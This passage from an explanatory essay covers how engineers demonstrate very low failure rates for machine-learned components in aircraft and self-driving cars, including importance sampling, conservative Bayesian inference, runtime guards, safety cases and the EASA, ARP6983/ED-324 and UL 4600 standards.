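Suppose strong glare occurs on 1 approach in 10,000, but engineers include it in half of 6,000 simulated runs. Each failure in glare then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If three of the glare runs fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 3 × 0.0002/6,000, or 1 in 10 million. Random simulation would need tens of millions of runs to produce as many failures.

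Engineers can learn very little about ordinary approaches from the estimate. A single failure without glare would have a weight of 2 and raise the estimate to about 1 in 3,000. The 3,000 runs without glare only show that failures there are rarer than about 1 in 1,000, so engineers need another reason to believe that nearly all failures occur in glare. If glare is ten times as common as they think, the part of the estimate that comes from glare is ten times too low.

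Well-chosen test conditions can make estimating failure rates much faster. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, then tested a real automated car among them on test tracks. They reported estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. The estimates depend on their model of how often human drivers make those manoeuvres.

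### Starting with some confidence

Littlewood and Strigini's pessimistic prediction applies when engineers know nothing else about the system. Conservative Bayesian inference also uses what engineers know from examining the design. It starts with a stated confidence that the system has no faults and makes the worst possible assumption about the failure rate if the system does have faults.

In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers start with 95 per cent confidence. After n hours without a failure, the probability of another 10n hours without one is at least 96.4 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if they had started with no information.

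Most of that comes from the initial confidence, because anyone who is 95 per cent sure that a system has no faults is already at least 95 per cent sure, before the first test, that it will never fail. The tests contribute more to reducing the probability of failure on the next trial. With the same initial confidence, this probability is at most about 0.019/n after n failure-free trials, so 190,000 of them bring it down to 1 in 10 million. Without the initial confidence, this would take about 10 million trials.

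The method suits a simple guard much better than a trained model. A model that misclassifies one known picture in 100 certainly has faults, so the initial confidence that it is perfect is zero.

Bloomfield and Rushby extend the argument to operation in stages, which they call bootstrapping. A new aircraft system might need to run for only 100,000 hours without failure in its first year, because few copies are flying. By the tenfold rule, 10,000 hours of testing can support that claim, and the first year's experience then supports the larger fleet of the second year. The vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping from tests and accumulated experience alone, but accepts it when engineers have good prior grounds for confidence. The estimated risk is also higher for early passengers than for later ones, and the sequence restarts whenever a trained model is retrained.

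### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a defined set. When it succeeds, further tests on that set add nothing. It worked for Boeing's collision-avoidance network, described earlier, because distances and directions are few enough to describe exactly.

A partial proof can reduce the testing needed. If a system is allowed one failure in 10 million trials overall, and engineers prove that it is safe in 99.9 per cent of its operation, it is allowed one failure in 10,000 trials in the remaining 0.1 per cent. They can demonstrate that rate with 30,000 trials if they can produce those conditions at will.

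Verification is much harder for systems that use cameras. According to the National Academies, researchers test their verification methods on data sets of small pictures, and these methods are orders of magnitude short of handling current perception models. Some methods repeatedly divide a problem into cases, and the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of successive divisions. Researchers also usually prove only that a network is robust to small pixel changes, which does not cover fog or snow. They can train a second network to imitate such weather, but the proof then covers only the imitated weather.

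### Minimising trust in the model

Airliners meet their 10⁻⁹ requirement without being tested for 115,000 years. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers combine a feasible amount of testing with a detailed understanding of the design. They can trace each line of code to a requirement and explain why that requirement keeps the aircraft safe.

No one understands a large trained model in this way, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the safety argument should rely on it as little as possible. They say it should be guarded by conventional components, which engineers can examine and test in the usual way. They contrast this approach with trying to make the model itself trustworthy through better training, tuning and examination. Those efforts can improve the model, but they do not yet justify a claim that its failure rate will stay below a stated limit.

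Their clearest case is an uncrewed aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect that the aircraft is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. The argument therefore does not depend on the neural network that flies the aircraft.

A self-driving car doesn't fit so well, because its guard also has to detect pedestrians. A guard that used only radar and emergency braking would not cover every hazard. One American study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against cars crossing at a junction.

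They propose layers like those in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, another intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a third, simple system shuts it down if necessary. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, and the middle layer makes shutdowns rare enough to be tolerable. In a car, the middle layer could be a second, differently trained perception system, with emergency braking as the final layer. They also suggest using several specialised guards, such as one for heavy traffic and another for motorways, with a reliable way of recognising which applies.

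This plan still needs a guard that can recognise every serious hazard without learned perception, and nobody has demonstrated one for city driving. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches are necessary in such cases. They also suggest changing the operation, for instance by giving an automated shuttle bus its own track. The case for guards is therefore much stronger for aircraft in reserved airspace than for cars among pedestrians.

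The National Academies reached a similar view in 2025, based on knowledge up to the end of 2024. They compared an image classifier's 97.0 per cent accuracy with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ they give as a common baseline for safety-critical systems, and found that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close the gap. At face value, other safeguards would have to catch all but 1 in 30 million of the classifier's errors. The comparison is rough, because the classifier's accuracy is measured per image and safety targets are usually set per hour. The 97.0 per cent figure is for a 2019 network, and answers appear to have been counted as right if the correct label was among five guesses.

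The National Academies attribute the gap partly to how machine learning researchers and safety engineers work. Machine learning researchers mostly measure the average performance of a single component, which gives rare events little weight. Safety engineers start from hazards and judge the whole system. The National Academies call for a new engineering discipline that combines the two approaches, with data sets that record how much harm each kind of error could do.

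### When statistics may be enough

Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is strongest for failure rates around 10⁻⁹ per hour. Many useful functions can tolerate much higher rates. For example, an advisory tool that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours needs 3,000 hours of failure-free testing, which a small company can afford.

Large fleets also shorten the testing time. American roads had 1.18 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per vehicle mile in 2016, so about 250 million miles without a death would show a rate no higher than that. A fleet of 2,000 cars, each covering 150 miles a day, would drive this distance in 2.3 years. Supporters of statistical evidence can add that road testing measures the whole system in real conditions, including failures that the designers did not foresee. They can also point out that confidence in traditional methods rests partly on the good record of aircraft built that way, which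 is itself statistical evidence.

Both points are sound, but the fleet has to carry passengers before the evidence exists, and its software must stay the same throughout. If the company retrains the model every three months and restarts the count each time, it would need about 18,000 cars. It is also unclear whether matching human drivers would satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even a tenfold reduction in deaths would be nowhere near enough. The fleet of 2,000 cars would need 23 years to demonstrate a reduction of that size.

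Statistical evidence can therefore be enough for functions with modest failure-rate targets, and for confirming a fleet's safety record once it is in service. Engineers need other evidence to show, before a system carries passengers, that catastrophic failures will be rare enough.

### The safety case

Engineers bring these different kinds of evidence together in a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The argument starts from one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. A simplified case for a landing camera might claim at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ unwarned dangerous errors per approach:

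| Smaller claim | Evidence | What an assessor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The alert limit separates safe errors from dangerous ones | Hazard analysis | Does it include landing on the wrong runway? |
| The model makes a dangerous error in at most 1 approach in 1,000 | Tests on new runways | Do the tests include enough bad weather? |
| The monitor misses at most 1 in 5,000 of these errors | Injected faults | How do they compare with natural faults? |
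| The aircraft can go around after every warning | Simulator and flight tests | Can the same cause disable the go-around? |

Multiplying the figures in the second and third claims gives 2 × 10⁻⁷. Unlike a list of completed tests, the argument shows where this number comes from and which assumption would invalidate it if false. But a weak claim can be easy to miss among strong ones in a tidy argument, so Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to actively look for reasons the case might be wrong.

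### What European aviation guidance asks for

In aviation, the assessor is a public authority. EASA has published concept papers setting out what it expects from companies that apply to use machine learning. They centre on learning assurance, meaning planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process and show that the model performs well enough on new data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the main objectives:

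| EASA objective | What the applicant provides |
|---|---|
| DM-07 and DM-08 | Evidence that the data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled |
| LM-02 and LM-05 | Performance measures, and results on independent data |
| LM-03 | A record of the training tools, with extra checks if the safety argument relies on them |
| LM-04 | Numerical bounds on the model's performance on new data |
| LM-06 | Evidence that converting the model for the aircraft's computer did not make it worse |

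Ordinary software tests would not show that the failure rate is low enough. Testers usually check that their tests exercise every part of a program, but Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single input can exercise every part of a neural network.

LM-04 comes closest to asking for a failure rate. A standard bound for n independent test cases, with 95 per cent confidence, is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √[(ln 20)/(2n)].

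With 10,000 cases, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. If the model makes no errors, the rule of three gives a tighter limit on the error rate of 0.03 per cent, which is still 3,000 times 1 in 10 million. An applicant can therefore satisfy an objective of this kind without coming near the low failure rates that the most critical functions need.

Aviation gives each component a development assurance level, from A, where an error could cause a catastrophe, to E, where an error would have no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only at levels C, D and E, and only if their training ends before they enter service. A camera guiding an airliner through cloud would probably need level A or B.

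The guidance is still being turned into regulation. In response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act, EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) has also drafted a third version of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and operations with no human user present. The consultation on that draft ended on 12 August.

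The FAA in the United States has worked from individual applications instead. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that advises pilots on the best cruising height, replacing a slower conventional calculation. It is a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be acceptable, including a description of the training data and the conditions of use. This is a sensible first case, but its success would provide little evidence about networks whose errors a pilot cannot catch.

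### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a common standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, for learned components in aircraft and air traffic control. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before the component is used, and only up to level C. Companies must still assess the hazards of the whole system, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment calls for a higher level.

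The committee describes its approach as performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted amount of error. This approach is closer to the statistical view than Bloomfield and Rushby's. The limit at level C makes the approach easier to defend, because the standard doesn't cover the strictest failure-rate targets.

A first vote within SAE produced about 1,800 comments by April 2025, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would need is due in June 2027.

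### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of cars, lorries and other products that operate without human supervision. Its third edition appeared on 17 March 2023 and added self-driving lorries. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), still listed that edition as the latest in June 2026.

The standard lists topics that a safety case should address, and designers are expected to add others for their own product. It sets no maximum crash rate. According to its scope, the requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable case, so a company that follows every item still has to show that its argument is sound.

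UL 4600 also requires companies to keep testing the argument after launch using safety performance indicators, which measure whether its smaller claims still hold. One example is how often a car passes within a metre of a pedestrian. Close passes are much more common than collisions, so they provide evidence sooner. If there were 1,000 close passes for every collision, a limit of 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour would correspond to 10⁻⁵ close passes per hour. Driving 300,000 hours without a close pass could demonstrate that the rate is within this limit, and 100 cars in continuous use could drive that in about four months. But engineers can only measure the ratio of close passes to collisions by counting collisions, and a new model may have a different ratio from the old one.
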